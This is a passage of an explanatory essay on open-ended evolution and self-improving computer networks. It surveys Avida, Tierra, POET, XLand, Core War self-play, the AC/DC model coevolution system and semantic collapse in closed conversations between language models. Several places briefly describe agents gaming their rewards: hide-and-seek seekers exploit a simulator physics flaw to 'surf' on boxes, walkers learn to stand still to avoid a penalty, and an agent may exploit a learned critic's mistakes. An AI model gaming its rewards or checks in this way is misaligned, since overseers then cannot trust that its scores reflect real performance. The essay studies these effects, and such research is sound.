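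Now suppose that the stock already contains a 7-bit adder and a full adder. To make an 8-bit adder, the program only has to join them so that the full adder handles the last pair of digits. Under Arthur and Polak's wiring rule, each input of the second part stays free with probability 0.2, and otherwise connects to a random output of the first. A correct join leaves two of the full adder's three inputs free for the new digits. The third must connect to the carry, which is one of the 7-bit adder's eight outputs. Any of the three inputs can take the carry, so the chance of a correct join is

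3 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 1/8 = 0.012,

or about 1 in 83. If the program picks two parts from a stock of 100, with all equally likely, it gets this pair in the right order once in 10,000 tries. The odds of the whole event are then about 1 in 830,000, which is well within a computer's reach. The 7-bit adder can arise from a 6-bit one in the same way, and so on down.

### Taking the stepping stones away

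If stepping stones explain the result, removing them should prevent it. Arthur and Polak took the full adder off the short list of needs and left everything else in place. In a million steps, the program didn't find even a 2-bit adder. When the full adder was on the list, the 2-bit adder sometimes appeared before the full adder, because circuits on the way to a full adder were also useful parts for a 2-bit adder. Listing the full adder could therefore help even before the program had built one.

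They also tried truth tables filled in at random. The usual stepping stones often did not lead to these tables when they were set as final goals. Random tables also worked less well than the original stepping stones when they replaced them with tables of the same size. Combining parts works best when hard problems contain easier ones in a repeating pattern, as long addition repeats the addition of single digits. If the problems in a network's surroundings lack such a pattern, a growing stock of parts may be little help.

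Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), had already found a similar effect in Avida, where digital organisms change by mutation and no mechanism packages useful code into parts. Each population began with 3,600 copies of a 50-instruction program, in which 15 instructions did the copying and the other 35 did nothing. The organisms could also read strings of 32 binary digits, and they received extra processor time for outputting the right answer to any of nine logic functions. The reward doubled an organism's speed for NOT and NAND, and rose in stages to a factor of 32 for the hardest function, EQU.

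EQU compares two strings and outputs a 1 wherever they agree. It needs at least five NAND operations, and the shortest program the team could write for it took 19 instructions. Unlike Arthur and Polak's program, Avida gave no credit for an answer with even one wrong digit, so only the simpler functions could serve as rewarded steps toward EQU.

EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations when all nine functions earned rewards. In 50 more populations, the team rewarded only EQU, and it never evolved, although these populations produced more variants, about 21.5 million each on average compared with 12.2 million.

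However, no particular step was essential. The team ran 36 further versions of the experiment, each with no reward for one or two of the simpler functions. EQU evolved in at least one population in every version, and in 124 of the 360 populations overall. That is 34%, compared with 46% when every function earned a reward, a difference that could be due to chance. Avida's simpler functions offered many routes to EQU, whereas the short list of needs for adders seems to have had one bottleneck. A system loses less from a missing stepping stone when more others could take its place.

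The researchers could follow every mutation and see how EQU evolved. In the population they studied most closely, the first organism to perform EQU had 60 instructions, and removing any one of 35 of them destroyed the function. A single mutation had completed it, since the other necessary instructions were already there. Twenty-two of the 35 were also needed for simpler functions.

The mutation just before that one had been harmful. It destroyed the organism's ability to perform NAND and cut its fitness by more than half. Only two organisms ever carried that version of the program, but when the team reversed the mutation in the first organism to perform EQU, EQU disappeared. An intermediate step can therefore be worse than what came before it, and a procedure that immediately deletes every inferior variant would have blocked this route to EQU.

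### Where the needs came from

Both experiments ran without human intervention, but people had decided beforehand what would count as useful. Lenski and colleagues foresaw the complaint that they had "stacked the deck" by rewarding simpler functions on which the complex one could build. They answered that evolutionary theory requires this. They were asking whether mutation and selection can produce a complex feature when simpler ones are useful, and their answer is a good one for that question. The question is different for a self-directed network, because nobody has arranged for the simpler things to be useful.

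Arthur and Polak's short list of needs also contained some knowledge of the solution. They chose needs that they knew would help in building an adder, and the search failed without the full adder. They would have preferred needs that came from agents in an artificial world where adders and comparators had proved useful, but left out this complication.

A fixed list also limits progress. A program that had met all 87 needs exactly could improve only by finding circuits that did the same jobs with fewer parts. The Avida lineage described above performed all nine rewarded functions by the 306th of its 344 recorded genetic changes, and after that it could gain only by copying itself more efficiently.

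Technologies can create new needs. Cars created a need for petrol stations, repair shops and better roads, and each of these required further inventions. Arthur and Polak say that such needs, alongside human ones, help drive the development of real technology. If this also happened in a network, nobody would have to list every need in advance, because each invention could add to the list.

Arthur and Polak's model supports this reply only in part. A circuit that met no listed need could stay in the stock as long as another active circuit used it as a part, so one technology did create a use for another. But when a better design replaced the larger circuit, the smaller one could lose its only use and disappear, sometimes along with its own parts. Every chain of uses had to end in a need on the list. Similarly, the need for petrol stations depends on people wanting to drive. Technologies can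 create further needs, but this doesn't explain where the first needs come from.

With a blind start, programs first need memory and processor time. They can create further needs by becoming problems for one another, as parasites did in Tierra, but so far the resulting inventions have mostly been ways of copying and surviving. With an inherited start, the network also has a written record of what people have wanted, including many unsolved problems. It could take its first needs from that record without anyone drawing up a list, although they would still be human needs.

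## What pushes a system to improve when nobody sets its tasks?

Arthur and Polak's circuits and the organisms in Avida improved at tasks people had chosen. A self-directed network has nobody to choose its tasks. Researchers have tried several substitutes: scarce resources, rivals, tasks the system makes for itself, and a built-in preference for whatever is new. Each has kept some system improving for a while.

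### Scarcity

Every computer network already has scarcity, because memory and processor time are limited. Tierra relied on little else, and it ended in stasis.

*Requirements for Open-Ended Evolution in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Taylor, 2015) lists five requirements for open-ended evolution. Individuals must be robust enough to survive until they reproduce. The medium must allow a practically unlimited variety of individuals and interactions. Individuals must be able to have offspring more complex than themselves. Mutations must often lead from one viable individual to another. Finally, something must keep driving the system to change. Taylor claims that these five are sufficient as well as necessary, but nobody can check this until someone builds a system that has them all.

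Scarcity meets only part of the fifth requirement. It makes some variants do better than others, but in unchanging surroundings the possible improvements run out. Suppose that programs can leave more copies only by copying themselves faster, and that copying takes one turn per instruction. A program of 80 instructions needs at least 80 turns, and a shorter one needs fewer, so programs get shorter over the generations until removing any instruction would leave them unable to copy themselves. After that, no mutation helps, even though the programs still compete as much as before.

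Taylor argues that the drive continues only if the surroundings keep changing which variants do well. In nature, other evolving organisms cause much of this change, either by interacting directly or by altering the environment, as beavers do when they build dams. Migration to new places also helps. Some of these pressures push towards greater complexity, while others only produce change.

Taylor's requirements can also conflict. Tierra and Avida stop programs from writing into one another's memory, except in space set aside for offspring. Taylor calls this a critical decision because it made the programs robust enough for prolonged evolution. But it also left them relatively isolated, with fewer ways to create problems for one another.

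### Rivals

In an arms race, each side's improvements make the other side's methods inadequate, so the tasks get harder without anybody writing harder ones. The most famous examples are programs that learned board games by playing against themselves.

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes an arms race that developed at OpenAI in a game of hide-and-seek in a simulated physical world. One to three hiders play one to three seekers in an area with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. Agents can move, grab objects, and lock them so that the other team can't move them. The seekers are frozen for the first 40% of each game. After that, the hiders score +1 at every step if no seeker can see any of them and −1 otherwise, and the seekers score the opposite. Agents get no reward for touching a box. They improve through reinforcement learning,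 which adjusts a program so that actions followed by reward become more likely.

At first the seekers chased and the hiders ran. After about 25 million games, the hiders had learned to build shelters by pushing boxes together and locking them in place. After another 75 million, the seekers had learned to drag a ramp to a shelter and climb in. It took the hiders only about 10 million more to learn to move the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them there before the seekers could move.

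The researchers expected the race to end there. But after 380 million games in total, the seekers were bringing a box to a locked ramp, climbing onto the box and "surfing" it to the shelter. This worked because the simulator let agents propel themselves even when they weren't touching the ground, and a box moved with the agent that gripped it. The hiders responded by locking all the boxes before they built their shelter.

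At 240 steps a game, 380 million games come to about 91 billion steps. The result also depended on the set-up. With one player on each side and no walls, only two strategies appeared. During training, a second neural network estimated how well each agent was doing, using information about the whole game, including what was hidden from the agents. Without that hidden information, agents trained with the same amount of computing never progressed beyond using ramps.

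Baker and colleagues thought a seventh strategy unlikely, because the game allows only a limited number. To test whether the agents had learned anything useful for other tasks, they trained them further on five such tasks in the same kind of world. Agents from hide-and-seek did slightly better on three of the five than agents trained from scratch or agents trained to explore. On tasks that involved moving objects, agents from the first stage, before any tool use, did about as well as later ones. The six rounds of invention had produced strategies for winning this game, but little that the agents could reuse in other tasks.

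### Going round in circles

Arms races can also repeat themselves. In a population of players who always choose rock, players who choose paper take over. Scissors then replaces paper, and rock replaces scissors. Each newcomer beats the players it replaces, yet after three changes the population is back where it started.

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) measured such cycles in Core War, a programming game from 1984. Its programs, called warriors, share a circular memory of 8,000 cells and take turns executing instructions. Code and data occupy the same memory, so a warrior can overwrite its opponent's instructions with one that stops whatever executes it. Some warriors scatter these instructions through the memory, some fill it with copies of themselves, and others scan for the opponent before attacking.

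The researchers started 96 runs, each from a different human-written warrior. In every round GPT-4.1 mini, a small language model from OpenAI, wrote new warriors and modified existing ones. The best became that round's champion, and the next champion had to do well in a battle against all the earlier ones. In a battle with N warriors and a limit of T steps, the warriors still running share N/T points equally at each step. If one of two warriors dies halfway through, it gets 0.5 points and the survivor gets 1.5, so a warrior scores more both by lasting longer and by eliminating others.

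Within a round, the system sorted its candidate warriors into a grid by how many parallel threads they started and how much of the memory they used. It kept only the best warrior in each square, even if that warrior was much worse than the best ones elsewhere. When the researchers reduced the grid to a single square, the search did significantly worse. Mediocre but unusual warriors had evidently helped the system find better ones.

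Using opponents that changed made a clear difference. In a separate experiment, the team evolved one warrior against each of 294 human-written opponents that never changed. Together, these warriors beat or tied with 96.3% of the opponents, but the average warrior beat or tied with only 27.9%. In the runs with many rounds, warriors became steadily better against human-written programs they had not faced before, and one of the strongest beat 80% of them.

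A cycle here is a trio of champions in which A beat B, B beat C, and C beat A. Training against the full history of champions produced 77% fewer cycles than training against only the latest champion.

However, this remedy also weakens the pressure to improve. The newest champion makes up half of the opposition in the second round but only a tenth of it in the tenth round, so each new champion changes the problem less. Behaviour did change more slowly over time, as Kumar and colleagues had partly expected. They had not expected warriors from separate runs to perform increasingly alike while their code stayed as varied as before. This convergence was weak and showed up only in statistics across many runs, but it suggests that an arms race in a fixed arena may favour one good general way of fighting over an endless series of new ones.

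### Tasks that the system makes for itself

Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) argue in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* that competition can't be enough if the contest never changes. Programs that compete at Go won't start writing poetry or inventing mathematics, however long they play. POET therefore changes the problems along with the programs that solve them.

Its problems are obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker. Each course has its own walker, controlled by a small neural network, and the first course is flat ground. The walker earns points for moving forward and loses 100 for falling. A course counts as solved when the walker reaches the end with a score of at least 230.

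POET makes new courses by randomly altering existing ones, for example by raising the stumps or widening the gaps. It does this only with courses whose walkers already score at least 200. An existing walker then tries each new course, and POET rejects the course unless

50 ≤ score ≤ 300.

Suppose a walker scores 240 on a course with low stumps. On one altered version it falls almost immediately and scores −90, so that version is too hard. On another it scores 310, so that one is too easy. On a third, with slightly higher stumps, it struggles but scores 120, so that version qualifies. POET gives priority to the qualifying courses that differ most from earlier ones. When it reaches its limit on the number of courses, it retires the oldest.

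The lower limit matters because it lets POET accept a course that no walker can finish yet, provided that at least one makes a reasonable start. In an earlier method, minimal criterion coevolution, a maze survived only if some existing program could already solve it.

Every walker keeps practising on its own course. From time to time, POET also tests walkers on one another's courses and replaces a course's current walker if another does better there. A walker can therefore solve one course using something it learned on another.

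The researchers tested whether this roundabout route was necessary by training new walkers directly on courses that POET had solved, using the same learning method. On three such courses, the best scores from five attempts were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6, while POET's walkers had scored above 230 on all three. The new walkers had learned to stop in front of difficult obstacles, because standing still avoided the penalty for falling.

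The original POET stopped producing new challenges after about 20,000 iterations. It described each course with a few numbers, such as stump height and gap width, and gradually ran out of courses that were different enough. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) replaced those numbers with small neural networks that draw the terrain. The networks can grow as they evolve, so in principle they can draw any landscape.

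But with arbitrary landscapes there was no obvious way to measure how different two courses were, so the researchers compared how the courses rank the walkers. A walker that keeps one leg raised may come last on flat ground but first among high stumps. If a new course puts the walkers in a new order, it probably tests something new.

The system converts the ranks into evenly spaced numbers from −0.5 to 0.5 and measures the distance between the resulting lists. Suppose three walkers get −0.5, 0 and 0.5 on one course and exactly the reverse on another. The distance between the two courses is

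√(1² + 0² + 1²) ≈ 1.41.

If a third course ranks the walkers in the same order as the first, the distance between the two courses is zero, however different they look. In a test on the original kind of course, reaching the same variety and difficulty took about 82% more computation with this measure than with the hand-made one. But this measure requires no knowledge of obstacle courses, so it could work for other kinds of problem.

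The team measured progress by counting courses that were neither too easy nor too hard for any walker so far, and that the system later solved. The count rose almost in a straight line over 60,000 iterations, which took about 12 days on 750 processor cores. The team found that it slowed a little after 30,000 iterations because harder courses took longer to learn. They still expected the count to level off eventually, because this walker can physically cross only so many obstacles.

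### A larger space of tasks

DeepMind built a much richer space of tasks called XLand. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes an XLand task as a combination of a three-dimensional world, a goal for each player, and the behaviour of the other players. Goals come from simple relations, such as being near something, being on it, seeing it or holding it, and their negations. The system can join these with "and" and "or". For example, a player might meet its goal either by holding a purple sphere while near a yellow one or by seeing an opponent. Hide-and-seek needs only one relation for each side, "see the opponent" for the seeker and its negation for the hider.

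The system generates training tasks based on how well its agents are doing, and it changes the rule for generating them as the agents improve. Each generation of agents learns partly by imitating the previous one and provides new co-players to train against. Choosing tasks this way worked much better than sampling evenly from all possible tasks. After training on about 700,000 games, the agent could score some reward on every test task that a human could solve, including versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag that it had never trained on. Scoring some reward is much less than mastering a game, but the agent used general methods, such as experimenting until it recognised that it had reached its goal.

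*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes AdA, an agent that DeepMind trained in an extended version of XLand. AdA can try the same task several times. The world resets between tries but AdA keeps its memory, so it can experiment on the first try and use what it learned on the next. The levelling-off in novelty that Hughes and colleagues noted in AdA may have happened because all its tasks were built from the same limited set of objects and rules.

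### Novelty and curiosity

A system can also do without tasks and reward novelty directly. In novelty search, each candidate's chance of reproducing depends only on how much its behaviour differs from that of earlier candidates in an archive. This can solve problems where rewarding progress towards a goal fails. In a maze where the corridor pointing towards the exit is a dead end, a program that rewards closeness to the exit keeps selecting candidates that enter that corridor. Novelty search gives them little reward once earlier candidates have explored it, so it favours candidates that go elsewhere.

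Novelty search still needs a definition of "different". Baker and colleagues showed how much the definition matters when they compared hide-and-seek with a curiosity reward, which agents received for reaching situations they had rarely visited. When the reward was based only on the boxes' positions on the floor, a single agent explored widely and moved the boxes a lot. When it also included the boxes' rotation and speed, or everything the agents could observe, the agents moved the boxes much less, because there were so many unfamiliar situations that they could earn the reward without doing anything interesting. To get useful behaviour, the researchers had to choose the relevant measurements by hand.

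Another form of curiosity rewards an agent when its predictions are wrong. Its weakness is the noisy-TV problem. An agent in front of a television showing static can never predict the next picture, so it keeps earning the reward by watching.

Rewarding an agent for its learning progress avoids this trap. In teacher-student curriculum learning, for example, one program picks the exercises on which another is improving fastest. If an agent's error rate on a task has fallen from 60% to 50% over the last thousand attempts, the task is worth ten points. Static and tasks the agent has already mastered are worth nothing, because its error rate on them isn't falling. But a trivial skill can earn as much reward as a valuable one, so an agent could spend forever learning to stack boxes in one pattern after another.

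*OMNI* (2023) uses a language model to judge which learnable tasks are also interesting. The paper presents this as difficult because nobody can write down a formula for "interesting". A language model can judge it because it has picked up some sense of what people find worthwhile from human writing.

In *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), a language model also writes the tasks, including the code for the simulated surroundings. The archive of earlier tasks soon becomes too large for the model to read at once, so it reads only a few related ones before proposing a new task. The system then finds the archived tasks most similar to the proposal, and a model judges whether the new task is different and worthwhile enough. The paper compares this to researchers who get an idea from a few papers and then search the literature to check that it is new. The check also makes sense because models are often better at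 judging answers than at producing good ones.

If the network starts with human knowledge, a judge trained on human text is the most direct way to avoid an endless supply of trivial novelties. However, the network then inherits human taste too. A fixed judge may also miss an invention whose value depends on later inventions that are absent from its training text.

### Language models and tasks that evolve together

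AC/DC, a recent system described in *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (Dai, Meinardus and colleagues, 2026), combines several of these ideas and applies them to language models. It starts with at least three versions of one base model, which developers have tuned for different purposes such as mathematics or programming. It then makes new models by blending the internal numbers of two parents and slightly altering the result, which takes far less computing than training a model from scratch.

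Meanwhile, a larger "scientist" model writes tasks, each with a question, an answer and a short program to score replies. If a task is too easy or too hard for the current models, the scientist adjusts it. At other times it writes a new variation. A judge model compares each proposal with the three most similar tasks in the archive and rejects it if it adds too little. The scientist then tries to solve its own task, which often exposes mistakes. If none of the evolving models can solve a task, the system replaces it with the task it was derived from.

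The system keeps models partly for their quality and partly for how much the set of tasks they solved differs from those of better models. At the end, it picks a small team of models that together solved as many of its own tasks as possible.

The researchers tested these teams on standard benchmarks, which were not used in the evolution. Their main measure, coverage, is the share of questions that at least one team member answers correctly. Across four families of base models, a team of eight averaged 10.2 percentage points higher coverage than a single large model from the same family, and 3.0 points higher than GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024.

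These comparisons favor the team, because it had eight attempts at each question and the large models had one. If eight models each have an independent 20% chance of answering a question, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83%. A fairer comparison is with an ordinary small model that answers eight times. The team beat that by an average of 2.0 points, with results ranging from a loss of 1.0 to a gain of 7.0 depending on the family.

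Coverage also depends on somebody recognising the right answer among the eight. When the system had to choose one answer, the team of models scored 7.2 points below GPT-4o and about the same as the large models from the same families. It still scored 1.1 points above the small model given eight attempts. So the evolved models did have slightly different knowledge, but much of their advantage disappeared without an outside source of correct answers.

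One result suggests that new tasks help keep a system improving. With eight models, letting the tasks evolve gave 3.6 points more than evolving the models on a fixed set of machine-written tasks. Three expert reviewers looked at 47 of the new tasks and judged 97.8% correct, 68.9% unlike those in standard benchmarks, and 37.8% creative. For 49 ordinary benchmark questions, the figures for novelty and creativity were 10.2% and 6.1%.

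Dai and colleagues list the system's limitations. The scientist model never changes, which limits the tasks it can generate. Blending mostly brings out and recombines skills that the starting models already had, so those models also limit the system. They have not yet run the process long enough to find out whether innovation continues at the same rate.

### What people still had to choose

In each of these systems, people made at least one decision that strongly affected the outcome. A network could take over some of those decisions more easily than others.

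The arena is the easiest to replace in part. Baker and colleagues had to build a world with ramps and boxes, whereas a real network already has memory to compete for, connections that fail and machines that slow down. But somebody must still design the instructions that its programs can execute, and with a blind start, that choice may matter more than any other. Taylor points out that in Tierra the machinery that interprets the code belongs to the simulated processor, so it can't evolve.

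A system can also greatly expand the range of tasks it can set itself. Enhanced POET replaced a handful of obstacle types with any terrain that a neural network can generate, and a language model that writes tasks as code can in principle set any problem that a program can represent. People then don't need to list the tasks, but choosing among them becomes much harder because most possible programs are useless as exercises.

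A network's acceptance rule often wouldn't need numbers like POET's 50 and 300. The network could keep any task that some of its programs solve and others don't, and use Enhanced POET's rankings to tell whether the task is new. Neither step requires knowledge of the subject, but both require a way to tell whether a program has succeeded. POET's designers defined success as walking forward, and XLand's designers chose the relations that define its goals. In AC/DC, the scientist model writes the scoring programs, which seem to be mostly right, at least for questions that a language model can answer.

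The judge of which tasks are interesting is the hardest part to hand over to the network. Dai and colleagues suggest letting evolved models take over writing the tasks, and a network could replace its judge in the same way, but it would need some basis for choosing between judges. If it relied only on ratings from other models in the network, the models could all drift together towards tasks that they happen to rate highly. To prevent this, some results have to be outside the judges' control, such as the processor time a program saves or the accuracy of its prediction about the next sensor reading. A faster program saves time however the models rate it, and no program in the network decides what the next reading will be.

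## What do sensors add?

A computer can measure processor time with its own clock, but sensor readings have to come from outside. One way to find out what sensors add is to ask what a closed system, which receives no information from outside after it starts, could do.

### How long a closed system can keep going

A machine is deterministic if its present state determines its next one. With n bits of memory, such a machine has 2^n possible states, so within 2^n steps it must return to a state it has already been in. It then repeats the same sequence forever.

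Take a tiny machine with 100 bits, enough to store twelve letters. It has 2^100, or about 1.27 × 10^30, possible states. At a billion steps a second, the longest possible run before a repeat is

1.27 × 10^30 ÷ 10^9 ≈ 1.27 × 10^21 seconds ≈ 4 × 10^13 years,

which is almost 3,000 times the age of the universe.

Most machines with n bits of memory would repeat a state long before going through all 2^n. If each state led to a randomly chosen next state, the first repeat would come after about 1.25 × 2^(n/2) steps on average. At a billion steps per second, that takes only 16 days with 100 bits, but about 5 × 10^13 years with 200. An ordinary computer has billions of bits, so a closed network's hardware would wear out long before the network ran out of states.

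A system can avoid repetition without inventing anything, though. For example, a 100-bit counter that adds one at every step visits all 2^100 states before repeating. Adams, Jacopin and colleagues (2024) also use counting as an example in *An Open-Ended Approach to Understanding Local, Emergent Conservation Laws in Biological Evolution*. They argue that researchers understand quite well how a fixed rule can produce new states forever, but much less well how a system could keep producing new rules from within.

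López-Díaz and colleagues studied networks of 100 on/off nodes, which also have 2^100 states. Their measure rises when a network keeps moving between different long cycles. The ordinary deterministic networks scored zero because they can never leave a cycle once they enter it. Switching randomly between two sets of rules gave some networks high scores, but networks with more uneven wiring and irregular timing still scored near zero. Randomness can therefore free some closed systems from a repeating cycle, but this measure doesn't assess whether they do anything useful afterwards.

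### What calculation cannot supply

A more serious limit concerns knowledge. Let X be some fact about the outside world, Y everything the network holds at the moment when somebody seals it off, and Z anything it later works out from Y. Write I(X; Y) for the mutual information between X and Y, which is the number of bits by which knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. The data processing inequality states that

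I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y).

Processing can preserve or lose information about X, but can't add any. Z is computed from Y alone, or from Y and random numbers generated inside the machine, so anyone who already has Y learns nothing more about X from Z. Y and Z together therefore carry exactly as much information about X as Y does, and Z alone can't carry more than Y and Z together.

Suppose that rain and dry weather are equally likely, and a rain sensor is right nine times out of ten. One reading provides 0.53 bits of the one bit needed to know whether it is raining, and no amount of computing on that reading can add more. A second such sensor with independent errors raises the total to 0.74 bits.

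Sensors also limit how fast a network can learn about its surroundings. A thermometer that sends 16 bits a second delivers at most about 63 megabytes a year, and much less new information if each reading is easy to predict from the last. In an air-conditioned machine room, where the temperature barely changes, the thermometer would soon provide little new information.

A closed system can still work out the consequences of what it already holds without violating the inequality. For example, a 600-digit number that is the product of two large primes completely determines those primes. They add no information in this sense, yet finding them could take more computing than anyone has. Much of software is similar. The code of two sorting routines and the machine's instructions determine which routine needs fewer steps, so a closed network could keep discovering faster ones for a very long time.

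Y holds almost no information about the outside world with a blind start, but an enormous amount with an inherited start, including findings in separate fields that nobody has yet put together.

Self-play in the board game Go shows how much a program can learn from computation alone. The program plays both sides, the rules determine who won, and the program adjusts itself to make winning moves more likely. *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (Schaul, 2024) counts DeepMind's AlphaZero among the methods that reach mastery by learning purely from scratch. Such learning doesn't violate the inequality, because the rules of Go already determine which moves are good. But self-play can't teach the program how a particular human opponent tends to play, because that is a fact about the outside world.

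### Learning without a world

Schaul imagines a closed system that contains a learning agent. An outside observer measures how well the agent performs but can't pass the result back in. The final test of usefulness proposed for the network works in much the same way. Schaul argues that such an agent can master "any desired capability" if the system meets three conditions: feedback, coverage and scale.

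Feedback guides what the agent learns. It has to come from a stand-in for the observer's judgement, such as a scoring rule or a critic program. The stand-in must keep matching that judgement as the agent changes, because learning can correct the agent's behaviour but not the feedback.

Coverage requires the agent to keep encountering a wide enough range of situations, even though its own behaviour largely determines which ones it encounters. A critic that always ranks good designs above bad ones doesn't help if the agent never produces a good design. Poor coverage may explain why amateurs can learn to use certain odd strategies to beat strong Go programs, if those programs rarely encountered the positions these strategies create in their own games.

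Scale means enough memory and computing power. Schaul mostly sets this condition aside, because a shortage of computing may be temporary.

His example is a hypothetical system that looks for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture connected with prime numbers. The system contains a program that checks proofs, a collection of theorems and conjectures, and an agent that earns one point for each new valid proof of a statement in the collection. The agent can also write and store lemmas, smaller results that help prove larger ones. Over time it could learn to break hard theorems into lemmas and to write lemmas it can reuse. These would be stepping stones like the full adder in Arthur and Polak's experiment, and the agent could find them without observing anything outside the system.

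Mathematics suits a closed system because fixed rules decide whether a proof is valid. Schaul acknowledges that this avoids most of the difficulty with feedback. He thought none of the training methods used in 2024 would be enough for language in general. Predicting the next word gives clear feedback, but it can't lead beyond the training text and only loosely matches what people want from a model. Human ratings are a closer match, but the system is no longer closed if people keep supplying them. A program that imitates human ratings can run inside the system, but the agent may learn to exploit the program's mistakes.

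Schaul proposes using many narrow "language games", such as debates and negotiations, each with its own scoring rule. A second critic decides which games are worth playing, and it can wait until the agent has played a game for a while before judging it. This makes the critic's job easier because it no longer has to judge every sentence, but it still needs some standard for what is worthwhile.

Because of the data processing inequality, the feedback condition can be hard to meet. Suppose the agent is meant to design stronger alloys. Whoever seals the system must first put in enough knowledge of metals for the critic to rank alloys roughly as a testing machine would. Where that knowledge is wrong, the agent will learn to design alloys that the critic ranks higher than a testing machine would.

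### Language models in a closed conversation

Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, tested whether language models keep exploring new ideas when they receive only one another's output. In the basic version, three copies of a model wrote messages to one another with no topic, task or reward. Each copy saw the recent conversation and some older messages that a memory system retrieved. The main experiment had 15 runs of 1,000 rounds, three for each of five models, including the recent GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The full study covered ten models.

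To track meaning, the researchers cut each run into blocks of ten rounds and had another model turn each block into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The distance between two blocks is one minus the cosine of the angle between their lists, so it is 0 when the lists point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles.

The models kept using new words, but the meaning soon stopped changing. The last 500 rounds of a run were on average only 0.192 away from the first ten, and the team found no clear further drift during those 500 rounds. In a separate analysis based only on which words occurred, the effective number of topics in a block also fell, from about 2.4 in the first hundred rounds to 1.6 in the last hundred. Kong and colleagues call this semantic collapse.

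People's discussions ranged more widely than the models' did. The team took six open questions from the discussion site Reddit, gave them to groups of three models, and compared 20,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of the models' discussion with the same amount from human commenters. The average distance from the opening passage was 0.507 for people and 0.367 for models, and it was greater for people on all six questions. More people than models took part in each discussion, but adjusting for the number of contributors only reduced the gap from 0.140 to 0.126. However, the commenters could draw on a lifetime of separate experiences and look things up between comments, so they were not a closed system.

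Kong and colleagues then tried thirteen kinds of intervention, but none reliably restored a wide range of coherent ideas. Among other things, they mixed different models, rewrote the instructions, removed the long-term memory, changed the size of the group, and weakened one model's tendency to agree with its conversation partner. Raising the randomness of word choice from the lowest setting to the highest multiplied Phi-4's vocabulary by about 36, but the model's average distance from the start of the conversation fell from 0.15 to 0.02. The team also trained a model with rewards for moving away from earlier meanings. This made separate runs differ more, but mainly because each repeated its own kind of nonsense.

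A single model reading its own earlier output also levelled off, so agreement between models can't be the only cause. In one model that the researchers could inspect, the components that copy earlier sequences became slightly more active as the conversation went on. As a possible explanation, the researchers suggest that this copying makes common material more common while rare material disappears.

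The study is good evidence that conversation alone won't keep a group of language models exploring. It is weaker evidence about a network that tests what it makes, because none of the thirteen interventions gave the models a problem with a checkable answer or an archive that kept the best results for later use. The researchers also didn't measure inventions, and they say their results don't show that closed groups of models are incapable of transformational innovation. They mention the data processing inequality only as an analogy.

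In one intervention, the team did bring in outside material, adding unrelated passages of text to GPT-4-mini's prompts every 30 rounds. Each passage moved the conversation away from its usual subjects only temporarily. The test was small, with three runs of 200 rounds on one model, and the team never wrote the passages into the models' long-term memory.

The random passages also lacked two more basic properties of feedback from a world, which depends on what the system tries and stays much the same when the system repeats the attempt. Suppose a model has written that a certain program will finish in ten seconds. A random passage about whales has no bearing on that claim. If the program actually takes forty seconds, running it will contradict the claim every time, however the models phrase it.

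### Surroundings that keep a system changing

*Formal Definitions of Unbounded Evolution and Innovation Reveal Universal Mechanisms* compares random noise with structured surroundings in a much simpler system. The "organism" is a ring of three to seven cells, each holding 0 or 1. At every step, each cell's new value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible rules. With a fixed rule, a ring of w cells must repeat within 2^w steps, or 128 steps for seven cells.

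The researchers let the organism's rule change during a run in three ways. In the noisy version, each of the rule's eight entries had a 50% chance of flipping at every step. In another version, a second ring of eight cells, which served as the environment, completely determined the organism's rule.

In the remaining version, the organism's new rule depended on its own state and current rule as well as on the environment. The computer compared how frequent each three-cell pattern was in the two rings. If a pattern occurred in the organism and was at least as frequent as in the environment, the computer flipped the rule's entry for that pattern. In one example, only the pattern 101 qualified, and flipping its entry turned rule 30 into rule 62.

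A run counted as open-ended if the organism's states or rules went more than 2^w steps without repeating and no fixed rule could have produced the same sequence of states. The table shows the percentage of runs that qualified.

| Cells in organism | Noise | Environment alone | Environment and own state, equal sizes | Environment and own state, environment 2.5 times as large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
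| 3 | 7.42 | 42.47 | 0.02 | 28.14 |
| 4 | 1.05 | 11.54 | 0.38 | 9.65 |
| 5 | 2.76 | 10.43 | 3.41 | 8.64 |
| 6 | 0.0052 | 0.27 | 0.03 | 5.82 |
| 7 | 0.00047 | 0.70 | 1.06 | 5.34 |

Contact with an environment prolonged innovation in this sense. Noise and complete outside control often worked for the smallest organisms but rarely for larger ones, and the team found no successes with either at eight cells. When the organism's own state also mattered, success declined less as organisms grew. In that case, a larger environment helped organisms of every size, while an environment half as large as the organism produced no successes.

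These are very small systems, and the test favours long, unusual sequences, whether or not they do anything. The environment also follows a fixed rule, so it eventually repeats as well. Most importantly for a network with sensors, influence ran only from the environment to the organism. The researchers expected richer behaviour if it ran both ways, but left that for others to test.

### Watching and intervening

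A network that has sensors but can't change what they measure can be misled about causes, because two things can occur together without either causing the other.

Imagine a network that records the temperature of its machines and the speed of their fans. The machines are busy half the time. A busy machine runs at 70°C with a slow fan and 60°C with a fast one, while an idle machine runs at 50°C and 40°C. A controller makes the fan run fast 90% of the time when the machine is busy, but only 10% of the time when it is idle. The average temperatures in the records are then

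fast fan: 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 40 = 58°C,

slow fan: 0.1 × 70 + 0.9 × 50 = 52°C.

A program that only watches finds that machines with fast fans are six degrees hotter, and might conclude that slower fans would cool them.

Now let the network set each fan's speed by tossing a coin. Busy and idle machines become equally common at both speeds, and the averages change to

fast fan: 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 40 = 50°C,

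slow fan: 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 50 = 60°C.
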